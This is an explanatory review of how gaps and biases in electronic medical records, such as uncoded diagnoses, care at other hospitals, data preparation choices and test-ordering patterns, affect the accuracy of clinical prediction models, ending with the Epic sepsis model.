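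About 3% of the selected non-white participants had a diabetes-range result under either model, so the extra tests were still useful. But HbA1c tends to run higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar, so some of the extra cases may be due to the test rather than to higher blood sugar. For anaemia, training on blood tests raised the share of cases found from 25% to 43% in people under 55, and from 12% to 23% in men.

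### Scoring a model on later diagnoses

Developers who have only records usually judge a model by whether it predicts later diagnoses. Jeong and colleagues compared the AUCs of the measured and five-year incident models on both standards.

| Condition | Standard | Trained on blood tests | Trained on later diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | Blood result at enrolment | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Anaemia | Diagnosis within five years | 0.63 | 0.70 |
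| Kidney disease | Blood result at enrolment | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Kidney disease | Diagnosis within five years | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Diabetes | Blood result at enrolment | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Diabetes | Diagnosis within five years | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The anaemia model trained on later diagnoses had the highest AUC of the four kinds for predicting later diagnoses, but the lowest for detecting low haemoglobin. A developer who chose by AUC for later diagnoses, the usual standard, would have picked a model that found 68 people with anaemia per 1,000 tested, while the model trained on blood tests found 92. For diabetes the choice hardly mattered, because doctors record most cases within a few years.

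Delayed diagnoses also make a model appear to predict diabetes further ahead than it does. Among participants who got their first diabetes record in the year after enrolment, 48% already had a diabetes-range result when they enrolled. For about half of this group, a model that appears to predict diabetes a year ahead is detecting diabetes they already have. The share was 13% among people who got their first record two to five years after enrolment.

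### A correction that knows the recording probability

Correction methods usually rely on guesses about how the recording probability varies between patients. Jeong and colleagues could estimate it from the blood tests, so their correction had an unusually good chance of working.

They also pointed out that case finding needs a different formula from ordinary risk prediction. If there are no false records, the recording formula gives the total rate of disease as p = g/s, where g is the recorded rate and s is the probability that a case is recorded. But a clinic looking for new cases tests only people without a record, and their rate of disease is (p − g)/(1 − g).

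Suppose one group has a recorded rate of 9% and a recording probability of 0.9, and another has a recorded rate of 4% and a recording probability of 0.5. Dividing by the recording probability gives total rates of 10% and 8%, so the first group ranks higher with or without this correction. Among people without a record, however, the rate is 1/91, or 1.1%, in the first group and 4/96, or 4.2%, in the second. The clinic should therefore test people in the second group, even though its total rate is lower.

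In the anaemia data, a boosting model trained on recorded diagnoses, with a smaller set of predictors that excluded diagnosis codes, found 67 cases per 1,000 people tested. Dividing by s raised this to 70, and the formula for people without a record raised it to 81. Training directly on the blood tests gave 90. The correction also helped for kidney disease, where it came close to direct training. For diabetes, it clearly helped only with logistic regression.

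The correction needs blood tests to estimate s, but a model could instead be trained directly on those tests. The correction would be most useful if a small sample of tests were enough to correct a large set of records. The researchers tested this using blood results from a random 10% of the training participants. The correction and direct training did about equally well for diabetes and kidney disease, and direct training did better for anaemia.

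### Outcomes recorded in another hospital's files

In UK Biobank, the disease was missing from the records mostly because nobody had coded it. In the United States, a diagnosis may be missing because it was recorded only at another hospital. Most hospital networks there keep their own EMR, without data on the care their patients receive elsewhere. Researchers call this EHR discontinuity and measure it by linking an EMR to insurance claims, because an insurer such as Medicare, the public programme for people aged 65 and over, gets the bills from every provider.

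An EMR can omit much of a patient's care and many serious outcomes. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* (Lee, Lu and colleagues, 2026) linked the University of Florida's EMR to Medicare claims for older patients with type 2 diabetes, about 12,900 a year from 2013 to 2020. On average, the EMR contained 38% of their visits and hospital stays, 68% of their deaths, 64% of their heart attacks and 52% of their strokes. It contained a diabetes diagnosis for only 66% of the patients, although all of them had diabetes according to Medicare.

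A check within the EMR would have missed this. Of the patients whose EMR contained an HbA1c result in the diabetic range, 98.6% also had a diabetes diagnosis there, because the results and diagnoses came from the same visits.

Lin, Singer and colleagues (*Identifying Patients With High Data Completeness*, 2018) developed a way to find patients with fairly complete records without linking to claims. They measured the share of encounters that the EMR captured for each of 183,739 patients aged 65 and over in two American networks. They then modeled that share from signs of regular care in the network, such as routine check-ups and repeated visits to the same doctor. Errors in 40 variables that matter for research were 3.5 to 5.8 times smaller in the fifth of patients with the highest predicted share than in the rest.

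Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023) applied this to prediction models in *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*. They built models on 180,950 Medicare patients in one Massachusetts network who had cardiovascular conditions or took cardiovascular drugs, and tested them on 103,061 in another. The models predicted three outcomes over the next year: death, major bleeding, and heart attack or stroke. Kar and colleagues split the patients into the 20% whose records were predicted to be most complete and the other 80%.

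Among the 80% of patients with less complete records, the EMRs contained only 21% to 28% of the heart attacks, strokes and major bleeds that appeared in either the EMR or the claims. Among the 20% with more complete records, they contained 55% to 66%. This difference was enough to reverse which group looked sicker. In the network used to build the models, the EMR alone showed a heart attack or stroke in 6.1% of the less complete group and 13.4% of the more complete group. With the claims added, the rates were 23.5% and 20.3%.

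Those last rates look too high. In the year before the study, about 7.5% of patients had a diagnosis of ischaemic stroke and 3.3% had a diagnosis of heart attack, so a true rate of over 20% in the next year is hard to believe. The claims probably also include codes for follow-up care or suspected events. If so, they overstate the share of events missing from the EMR, though they still show that this share varied greatly between patients.

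The missing outcomes also made the models look more accurate than they were. Among patients with less complete records, the AUC for heart attack and stroke was 0.75 when measured against the outcomes in the EMR and 0.66 when measured against the fuller outcomes. For major bleeding, it fell from 0.66 to 0.57, which is not much better than guessing. For death, which the EMRs captured about 80% of the time even in this group, the AUC was 0.74 against both sets of outcomes.

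Kar and colleagues recommend building models only on patients with complete records. Their models for those patients did better, with an AUC of 0.80 for heart attack and stroke against the fuller outcomes. But they tested each model on patients whose records were as complete as those it was built on, so the comparison doesn't show how a model built on the fifth of patients with complete records would work for everyone else. Patients with complete records also had a lower risk of death, with 4.7% dying within a year compared with 6.8% of the others.

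Selecting patients by the completeness of their records can itself introduce bias. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, linked EMRs to claims from Florida Medicaid, the state's public insurance programme for people with low incomes. They found that records were adequate for research once the EMR captured about 30% of a patient's encounters. Until they adjusted it, their model for finding patients with adequate records was biased against Hispanic patients, so a developer using it would have been more likely to leave out Hispanic patients whose records were adequate.

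### When more outcomes go missing in some groups

In the Duke University dissertation *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*, Yan (2025) calls the recording probability "observability" and uses "differential observability" for a recording probability that differs between groups.

One chapter estimates the share of readmissions that the EMR captured for dialysis patients at Duke's hospitals in North Carolina, counting readmissions within 30 days of leaving hospital. Duke's EMR contains only readmissions to Duke, but Medicare pays for dialysis patients of any age and so has claims for nearly all of them. Without linking individual patients, Yan's method gives more weight to Medicare patients across the state who resemble Duke's patients in age, sex, ethnicity, length of stay and diagnoses, then calculates their readmission rate. This estimates the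 true rate for Duke's patients. Dividing the rate in Duke's EMR by this estimate gives the share captured.

| Group | Readmission rate in Duke's EMR | Estimated true rate | Estimated share captured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 25.1% | 27.4% | 92% (87–98%) |
| Men | 24.8% | 25.3% | 98% (91–108%) |
| Women | 25.6% | 30.5% | 84% (77–91%) |
| Non-Hispanic white patients | 23.6% | 29.5% | 80% (69–92%) |
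| Hispanic patients | 15.1% | 26.3% | 57% (31–84%) |

In Duke's EMR, men and women have almost the same readmission rate. Women's true rate is estimated to be about five points higher, which a model trained on the EMR could not learn. The EMR captured more than 90% of readmissions for Black patients, who made up three quarters of the sample.

The figure for Hispanic patients is based on only 93 hospital stays, with about 14 recorded readmissions, so its interval is wide. The method also assumes that both sources code diagnoses in the same way, which is doubtful because 39% of the Duke stays had a code for essential hypertension, compared with 0.8% of the stays in the claims. A gap that large looks more like a difference in coding than in patients. The claims cover 2014 to 2018 and the Duke data 2015 to 2022, so a change in readmission rates over time would also affect the estimates.

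Duke's EMR recorded outcomes much more completely than the Massachusetts ones. Duke runs the only two hospitals in its county, and patients have less time to go elsewhere in 30 days than in a year. The chance that an outcome is recorded depends on the type of outcome and the local hospital market, so a figure from one hospital is a poor estimate for another.

In another chapter, Yan simulated patients to test whether developers should include a characteristic such as sex or distance from the hospital in a model when it may affect recording, and compared the predictions with the true risks. Including the characteristic made the errors more equal between groups if it affected only the true risk, and less equal if it affected only recording. Leaving it out was usually better if it raised the true risk and lowered the recording probability, as being a woman seems to do at Duke.

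The usual checks could not distinguish a characteristic that affects the disease from one that affects only its recording. When the characteristic affected only recording, calibration against recorded outcomes differed between the two groups by 37 percentage points if the model left the characteristic out, and by almost nothing if the model included it. The checks therefore favoured the model that included it, even though that model's errors were more unequal. Yan concludes that developers have to use outside knowledge to decide which kind of characteristic they have.

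### Audits of uncoded kidney disease

Researchers have compared codes with test results most often for kidney disease, because an ordinary blood test can detect it and its definition is precise. A patient has stage 3 (moderate) disease if eGFR stays between 30 and 60 for more than three months. Unlike UK Biobank, these comparisons rely on tests that doctors ordered, so they leave out people who weren't tested.

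REVEAL-CKD is the largest of these projects. Tangri, Moriyama and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence of undiagnosed stage 3 chronic kidney disease*, counted patients in six databases who had two consecutive results in the stage 3 range, more than 90 days apart. They classed a patient as undiagnosed if the record had no kidney disease code at any time up to six months after the second result.

| Database | Patients with stage 3 results | Without a code |
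|---|---|---|
| France | 20,012 | 95.5% |
| Japan | 90,902 | 92.1% |
| Germany | 26,767 | 84.3% |
| Italy | 65,676 | 77.0% |
| United States (TriNetX) | 250,879 | 64.3% |
| United States (Explorys) | 22,470 | 61.6% |

Few of the patients without a code got one later, only 3.6% in France and about a quarter in the United States, though follow-up was often only one or two years. In every database, women were more likely than men to lack a code, with odds 1.3 to 1.8 times as high after adjustment. Patients with milder disease and patients without diabetes or high blood pressure were also more likely to lack one. A model trained on these codes would associate diabetes with kidney disease partly because doctors look harder for kidney disease in patients with diabetes.

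Studies in other countries had similar results. Nie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics of patients with undiagnosed stage 3 chronic kidney disease*, found that 71.6% of 35,222 patients in 20 Chinese hospitals had no code for the disease. Pecoits-Filho, Lim and colleagues, in *High Prevalence of Unrecorded Stage 3 Chronic Kidney Disease*, found that more than half of patients in Australia, Brazil, Canada, England and Spain had no code.

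The exact percentages depend on the definitions. When Tangri and colleagues accepted a wider set of kidney-related codes, the share of patients without a code fell from 62–96% across databases to 54–90%. When they required only one low result in the TriNetX data, that share rose from 64% to 82%, because a single reading also picks up temporary dips.

AstraZeneca has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells Farxiga, a diabetes drug also approved for kidney disease. Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca decries low kidney disease diagnosis rates* (2023) reports that the company used REVEAL-CKD results to call for more diagnosis. AstraZeneca also funded the Chinese study and helped design it. Its involvement is a reason to look closely at the definitions, although the project published them along with results under alternative definitions.

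In the National Chronic Kidney Disease Audit, carried out in England and Wales in 2015 and 2016, about 30% of patients with test results showing stage 3 to 5 disease had no suitable code, according to *Association between practice coding of chronic kidney disease (CKD) in primary care*. REVEAL-CKD's figure for England was much higher, at 56%, but it covered only stage 3, the mildest of these stages and the one doctors are least likely to code.

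Coding can vary as much between neighbouring districts as between countries. *Do virtual renal clinics improve access to kidney care?* reports on 21,560 adults with kidney disease in four adjoining districts of East London, where practices had coded 87%, 80%, 54% and 49% of cases. After the practices got new software tools, the rate in the 49% district rose by half within a year. A model trained there before the change would have underestimated the number of new diagnoses afterwards, even if the amount of kidney disease had not changed.

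### Whether missing codes harm patients

All of these studies measure how much records differ from patients' actual disease. Showing that these differences harm patients is much harder.

A doctor may have noticed a patient's low kidney function result, discussed it with the patient and written it up as free text without coding the disease. Stewart, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Coded and uncoded chronic kidney disease*, warn that readers easily confuse uncoded disease with undetected disease, and that even peer reviewers do so.

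Codes may affect care. In British general practice, a kidney disease code triggers monitoring, vaccination reminders and prescribing alerts, as *Quantifying the impact of clinical coding in chronic kidney disease* explains. In the National Audit data, patients with a code had lower rates of cardiovascular hospital admissions, acute kidney injury and death than uncoded patients with similar disease. But practices that code carefully may also provide better care in other ways, and patients who attend regularly are more likely to get a code and to take their medicines.

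Nie and colleagues compared Chinese patients before and after they were diagnosed with kidney disease. After diagnosis, more patients received the recommended drugs, and kidney function declined more slowly. This is weak evidence that diagnosis helped, because doctors tend to diagnose kidney disease when results have just worsened, and patients selected at a low point often look more stable afterwards whatever their doctor does.

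The anaemia model that Jeong and colleagues trained on blood tests would find about 92 people per 1,000 tested, compared with 65 for the model trained on recorded diagnoses. They do not estimate the benefit of finding more cases, because it depends on how well treatment works in people whose disease nobody had recorded. Whether the 27 extra people would benefit depends on what is causing their low haemoglobin and whether treating it helps, which a trial could test.

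## Re-analyses: the same records prepared in different ways

Few developers have a blood test for every patient, as UK Biobank did, but they can still use records alone to find out how much a model depends on the way they prepared the data. They change one choice, such as which codes count as a heart attack, then rebuild the model for the same patients and compare the predictions. If the predictions change a lot, at least one version is wrong, but the comparison can't show which one because every version comes from the same records.

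### Which events count

*Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* applies this design to 89,491 Dutch patients aged 40 to 65. The model predicted a first heart attack, stroke or transient ischaemic attack from age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. In the reference version, the researchers used a one-year run-in period and filled in missing blood pressure and cholesterol values by multiple imputation. They counted an event if a practice entered a diagnosis code or started the patient on a drug that prevents clots, such as aspirin or clopidogrel.

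They then varied the data preparation in eight ways. In each of 50 rounds, they built a model on a random 70% of the patients, with records prepared in the new way, and tested it on the other 30%, with records prepared in the reference way.

| Change to the data used to build the model | Event rate in those data | AUC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | 7.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
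| Run-in of two or three years | not given | about the same | about the same | about the same |
| Events from diagnosis codes only | 3.4% | about the same | 0.84 | 2.31 |
| Only patients with no missing values | 11.4% | about the same | −0.52 | 0.60 |

An intercept of 0.84 means that the odds of an event were about 2.3 times as high as the model predicted (e^0.84 = 2.3). The model would predict a risk of less than 5% for a patient whose risk was 10% under the reference definition. The model built on patients with no missing values made the opposite error and would give the same patient about 16%. Only about 12% of patients had complete data, and practices tend to measure blood pressure and cholesterol in people they are worried about. The slopes nearly equal the factors by which the predicted odds were off, so they probably reflect the same overall shift and not a second problem.

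The AUC hardly changed because the five predictors ranked the patients in much the same order each time. A developer who looked only at the AUC would have seen almost no difference between a model that halves the estimated risk and one that raises it by half.

It is less clear that the model built on diagnosis codes was wrong. Diagnosis codes gave 4,505 events. Adding prescriptions for the more specific drugs gave 160 more, and adding aspirin gave another 2,071, so almost a third of the events in the reference version are aspirin prescriptions with no diagnosis code. Dutch doctors in 2007 also prescribed aspirin as a painkiller and for stable angina, so some of these patients probably had no heart attack or stroke. The true rate may lie between the rates from the two definitions, but determining it would require an outside source, such as hospital records. The size of the gap is also uncertain,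 because 4,505 events among 89,491 patients is 5.0%, not the 3.4% the study reports.

### Gaps in the predictors

Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, changed only the way they filled in missing predictor values. Their models predicted bloodstream infections from central lines, tubes that doctors place in a large vein. The data covered 30,862 periods when a patient had a line at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium in 2012 and 2013, and 970 of these periods (3.1%) led to an infection. Each day, the models used 21 predictors to estimate the risk of infection in the next seven days.

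The simplest methods filled in missing values with the median or the patient's last known value. More complex ones, including multiple imputation, predicted each missing value from the patient's other data. The missing-indicator method, like Groenwold's, filled in a fixed value and added a flag to show that the original was missing. Over 100 random splits of the data, the missing-indicator method did best, with an average AUC of up to 0.782. The median reached 0.776, and predicting each value once by regression came last at 0.768. Combining the indicators with the more complex methods raised the best result only to 0.783.

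Gao and colleagues also tested whether imputation needs to include the patient's outcome, as Groenwold's did. In the Leuven data, including it made no noticeable difference. They think this is because the predictors and the infections were only weakly related, so the result may not hold for outcomes that are easier to predict.

The comparison favored the missing-indicator method, because the patients used to build and test the models came from the same hospital in the same two years. Groenwold's simulation showed that the method's benefit can disappear when doctors change whom they test. At Gao and colleagues' hospital, for example, doctors rarely ordered tests for one of the predictors, the drug ciclosporin, after 2017. The method's gain of 0.006 in AUC over the median is small for a model that then depends on doctors' testing habits.

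### Patients who leave early

In *An empirical analysis of dealing with patients who are lost to follow-up*, Reps, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2021) studied people treated for depression, using Optum, an American database with the medical records of 93 million patients. Of the 86,360 patients they studied, 60.5% had less than three years of data after their diagnosis. Patients leave such databases when they change insurer, move away or die.

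They compared four simple strategies. To see how these differ, suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will have the outcome within three years, and that a random half of the patients leave halfway through. Of the 50 patients who leave and will have the outcome, 25 have it before they leave.

| Strategy | Rate learned in the example (true rate 10%) | AUC when the sickest 10% leave | AUC when the sickest 50% leave | AUC when the sickest 90% leave |
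|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone, and count leavers with no recorded outcome as not having it | 75/1,000 = 7.5% | 0.685 | 0.677 | 0.684 |
| Drop everyone who left | 50/500 = 10% | 0.684 | 0.676 | 0.654 |
| Drop leavers with no recorded outcome, but keep those with one | 75/525 = 14.3% | 0.675 | 0.607 | 0.590 |
| Keep everyone and use Cox regression | 10% | 0.685 | 0.681 | 0.676 |

The AUCs come from an experiment on nausea by Reps and colleagues. They needed an outcome for every patient, so they used a prediction model to fill in outcomes for those who had left. They then removed follow-up from the data used to build the models, either at random or from the sickest patients first, and tested each model on patients with complete follow-up. When patients left at random, the strategy made little difference to the AUC until 90% had left.

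The third strategy keeps every recorded outcome and uses only correct labels, but when the sickest patients leave, the only ones of them who stay in the data are those who had the outcome first. The model therefore learns that very sick people nearly always have it. With the sickest 90% leaving, the model greatly overestimated risk, and its AUC was 0.916 on the data used to build it but 0.590 on the test patients.

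Dropping everyone who left gave the best calibration, but the experiment's design favoured this approach. The filled-in outcomes came from a model based on recorded predictors, so patients who left had the same risk as similar patients who stayed. Their risks would differ if the outcome itself made people leave. For example, a model of sudden cardiac death that drops everyone who left would lose most of the people who died.

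Reps and colleagues also compared the strategies on 21 real outcomes, from insomnia to stroke. Over one year, the AUCs were similar except for a very rare outcome (acute liver injury) and one that often kills (ventricular arrhythmia and sudden cardiac death). Over three years, the third strategy was consistently worse. They advise keeping everyone, adjusting the predicted risks if the true rate is known, and testing the model both with and without the patients who left. The true rate must again come from outside the data.

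### Outcomes with the wrong date or meaning

In these comparisons, the researchers already had a usable outcome. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* lists more than 40 problems that arise earlier, when engineers and developers turn a hospital's databases into a table for a model.

Outcome labels often come from discharge codes, which coders usually enter for billing after the patient has gone home, without recording when the condition began. A code for pneumonia doesn't show whether the patient arrived with it or caught it on day six, so a developer can't tell whether a prediction made on day three came before the illness.

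Laboratory results have several time stamps, and the right one depends on how the result is used. Suppose a nurse takes blood on Monday and the laboratory reports bacteria on Tuesday evening. If the result is the outcome, the right date is Monday, because the result reflects the patient's condition that day. If it is a predictor, the right time is Tuesday evening, because nobody knew the result before then. If the developer dates the predictor to Monday, the model will seem to predict well on Tuesday morning by using a result that did not yet exist. The authors call this a temporal leak.

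Assessments can also vary by ward. Staff may check every patient for delirium on the neurology ward and after surgery, but check patients elsewhere only occasionally. A model trained on these records would then predict that patients on other wards rarely become delirious.

A competing event makes the outcome impossible. For example, a patient who dies or whose central line is removed can no longer get an infection from the line. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have their line removed on the first day, and 2 of the other 50 later get an infection. The real rate is 2%, but a method that treats the first 50 as if they were still at risk would give 4%. Gao and colleagues avoided this by modelling death and discharge as separate outcomes.

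A developer can fix most of these problems with good time stamps and advice from the hospital's staff. But the authors warn against correcting too much. A model trained on hand-corrected data will still receive uncorrected data when doctors use it, so it may do worse than one trained with the errors left in.

### Removing impossible values and incomplete patients

In *Beyond the Model*, Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested eleven ways of filtering data from American intensive care units. They built models on seven vital signs from the first 24 hours to predict death in hospital and a stay of more than three days in intensive care.

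Some filters removed only impossible values, such as the highest heart rate in the database, 9,999,999 beats per minute. Removing 507 of about 1.16 million heart rate readings cut the standard deviation from 9,291 to 24 and left the median at 86. Few people would object to this filter, even though removing impossible vital signs slightly reduced accuracy for long stays.

Other filters removed whole patients. One excluded anyone with at least 10% of their hourly values missing or zero. Patients may have gaps because they were in surgery, being scanned or moving between wards, so this filter changes who is in the data. It widened the gap in average vital signs between patients who died and patients who survived, which made deaths easier to predict. However, the paper contradicts this by also saying that every filter that removed patients made predictions of death worse. More clearly, the same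 filter could improve predictions of one outcome and worsen predictions of the other. Two research teams that use the same database with different filters may therefore be comparing their models on problems of different difficulty.

### Recovering missing entries with language models

Structured fields often lack facts that a doctor wrote in a note or that another entry implies. Hospitals have long paid people to look for these facts, which is slow. In *Using large language models to enhance clinically-driven missing data recovery algorithms*, Lotspeich, Collins and colleagues (2026) examined ten measurements of general health for each of 100 patients in North Carolina, and 413 of the 1,000 values were missing. Four reviewers spent 100 hours on the charts and recovered 45 of the missing values, using a list of diagnoses that suggest an abnormal value, such as diabetes for a missing HbA1c.

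The researchers then automated the search. The language model suggested more search terms, and a simple program looked for them among each patient's diagnosis codes. The model did not read any notes. The clinicians' original list recovered 51 values, the model's lists recovered 83 and 89, and a version that clinicians had checked recovered 73.

These figures do not show that the program was right, because nobody had measured the missing values and the true error rate is unknown. The extra values were all for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Its search terms included "infection", so the program counted conditions such as urinary tract infections, which the reviewers had judged irrelevant. The method can also only fill a gap with "unhealthy", since a diagnosis can suggest an abnormal result but the lack of one doesn't suggest a normal result. Across all 1,000 patients, it raised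 the median score for poor health from 0.33 to 0.40.

The results also depended on the details of the prompt or the version of the model. In an earlier version of the study, *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (Lotspeich, Wells and colleagues, 2025), the language model's list without clinical examples recovered 3 values, compared with 89 in the later version.

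Balaji, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Metastasis Extraction From Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer Clinical Notes*, used language models to determine from clinical notes whether lung cancer had spread. The cancer registry did not fully record this for 675 of 1,260 patients (54%). The researchers first tested the models on 116 patients whose registry entries were complete. The best model, MedGemma, agreed with the registry for 80% of patients. Judged against the registry, it identified 85% of the patients whose cancer had spread, and 75% of its positive results were correct.

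The researchers read the notes behind all 23 disagreements. In nine, the notes clearly described a cancer that had spread, and the registry was wrong or out of date. In six, the notes were ambiguous, and in another six they did not contain the information. The other two were plain mistakes by the model. Stronger language models now exist, but they could not have found the information missing from the notes in those six cases.

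The researchers hand-checked 20 of the 675 patients with missing registry entries, and MedGemma was right about 18 of them (90%). With so few patients checked, the true figure could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

Accuracy varies with the type of fact. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, two models extracted 69% and 59% of values correctly. Neither found any values for disease location, disease behaviour or family history of cancer. The first two need clinical judgement, and the third may be spread over several notes. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a model matched the existing data on radiotherapy patients 84% of the time, but a manual review found that about 7.5% of the existing data were wrong. A model that reads notes can therefore correct a database and fill its gaps,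 but someone has to check a sample of its work.

### What preparation cannot repair

Developers who prefer records can reasonably argue that these problems can be fixed. They can remove impossible values, correct time stamps, keep patients who left and search notes for missing facts. The order of the patients was also fairly stable in the Dutch study, so a practice that only needs to decide whom to invite first may not need perfect calibration. Developers can also fill in some missing diagnoses by taking labels from test results instead of codes, since most UK Biobank participants with an unrecorded condition later had the same test at their own practice.

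But the Dutch study found a stable AUC by comparing different sets of labels from the same records. Trying different codes would not have revealed the anaemia cases that Jeong and colleagues' models missed when trained on recorded diagnoses.

Preparing the records differently also can't recover facts that nobody wrote down. If a patient recovers from depression and stops coming to the clinic, no code, note or time stamp shows the recovery. If a doctor never orders a blood test, a language model can only estimate the result from other facts about the patient, as any imputation method does.

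When the patient is still present, asking about missing findings is better than guessing them. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) tested this on 1,200 artificial emergency cases with six standard risk calculators. A language model marked each finding in the notes as present, absent or unknown. Ordinary code then calculated the highest and lowest scores the patient could have, and asked the clinician a question only if the answer could change the decision. This took half as many questions as asking for every missing finding. Treating unmentioned findings as normal instead gave the right decision in only 91.2% of cases and rated 8.5% of patients as less urgent than they were. A developer using a ten-year-old database can't ask the patients, and has to either guess the answers or find data from people who were asked at the time.

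## Evaluations of working models: disease or clinicians' behaviour?

An EMR contains evidence of both a patient's condition, such as a blood result, and what doctors thought about it, such as their decision to order the test. A model can predict well from either. But if it relies on doctors' decisions, its predictions mostly reflect what they already suspect, which makes it less useful for finding something they have missed. Researchers have tried to separate the two by removing one kind of evidence and measuring how much accuracy remains.

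### What a test order reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients who attended two Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005. For 272 common laboratory tests, they compared the test result with the circumstances of the order as predictors of whether the patient would be alive three years after that year ended.

For 233 of the tests, simply having had the test was associated with survival, even after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22. Those 22 included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

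The time of the order also mattered. The white blood cell count, which can be abnormal in infections and some cancers, shows how much:

| Result | When doctors ordered the test | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% |
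| Abnormally high | At least a year after the last count | 95.3% |

Doctors seldom order a blood count at 4 am unless they are worried or the patient is already in hospital. Whether the patient was in hospital explained some, but not all, of the association with the hour of the test.

Agniel and colleagues then looked at 210 tests that patients often had more than once. In 174 of these, the results or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted better than the results in 118 of the 174 (68%). The best single predictor was most often the interval since the previous test.

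These models were deliberately simple, and each used only one type of test. A model with dozens of results and diagnoses might rely much less on timing. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day, so the hour of a test can carry biological information. The study shows that the timing signal is strong and easy to find, but it can't show how much a full-scale model uses it.

The amount of data in a record is related to how sick the patient is. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, looked at 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' scale, who have life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1. Keeping only patients with plenty of results therefore selects people at higher risk, as it did in the Dutch study.

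### Predicting outcomes from the hospital's charges

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well a model could perform using only doctors' actions. They used hospital charges, which itemise what staff did and used for each patient. The charges show that a patient had a troponin test, which detects heart damage, but not the result.

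Their data covered 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. They gave a neural network each patient's demographic details, the information available on arrival and first-day charges. They compared its AUCs with those of published models that used full records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
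| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the charges model's gain over guessing was between 78% and 89% of the full-record models' gain. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suspect that full-record models also get much of their accuracy by "looking over clinician's shoulders". They propose that a model should have to beat the charges model before anyone uses it to guide decisions about individual patients.

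The comparison is rough because the full-record figures come from a separate study of 216,221 patients at two hospitals. The charges model also used less information, because its data gave only the date of each charge. A patient admitted at 11:30 pm contributed half an hour of data, while the full-record models had 24 hours.

Similar accuracy also doesn't prove that the two kinds of model use the same information. A low blood pressure reading and an order for a drug that raises blood pressure give a model much the same information, so it could use either if it had access to both. The study does show that developers can't cite a high AUC as evidence that a model has learned about patients' bodies.

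A model that depends on orders can also mislead a doctor. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test because they suspect a dangerous condition. The result is normal and the doctor rules the condition out, but the model still rates the patient as high risk because the doctor ordered the test.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-studied example is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American EMR software company. The first version, released in 2018, was a weighted sum of entries in the record. It gave each hospital patient a new score between 0 and 100 every 15 to 20 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals used it to alert staff.

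In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested Epic's model on 27,697 of their hospital's patients. The AUC was 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives Epic's reported range as 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, the model identified a third of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

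Part of the gap came from the outcome label. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise.

Later tests elsewhere gave similar results on average, but the results varied widely between hospitals. The meta-analysis of three studies found an AUC of 0.65, and chance explained almost none of the variation between their results. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several diseases.

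### How a treatment order leaks the answer

The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, which can make a model appear to give early warning when it doesn't. Suppose a patient on a ward develops a fever and becomes confused. At 10:00 the doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures, which check the blood for bacteria.

A doctor orders antibiotics for a patient at 10:00, and the model runs at 10:20. In its training data, patients on antibiotics often turned out to have sepsis, so the new order pushes the score over the alert threshold. At 11:00 the laboratory reports that the patient's kidneys are failing, and the patient now meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluation that compares the alert with the formal criteria will count 40 minutes of warning, even though the doctor acted 20 minutes before the alert.

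*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters in 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, cultures or a lactate test before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues scored the model three times, using an earlier cut-off each time.

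| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, the model did no better than guessing.

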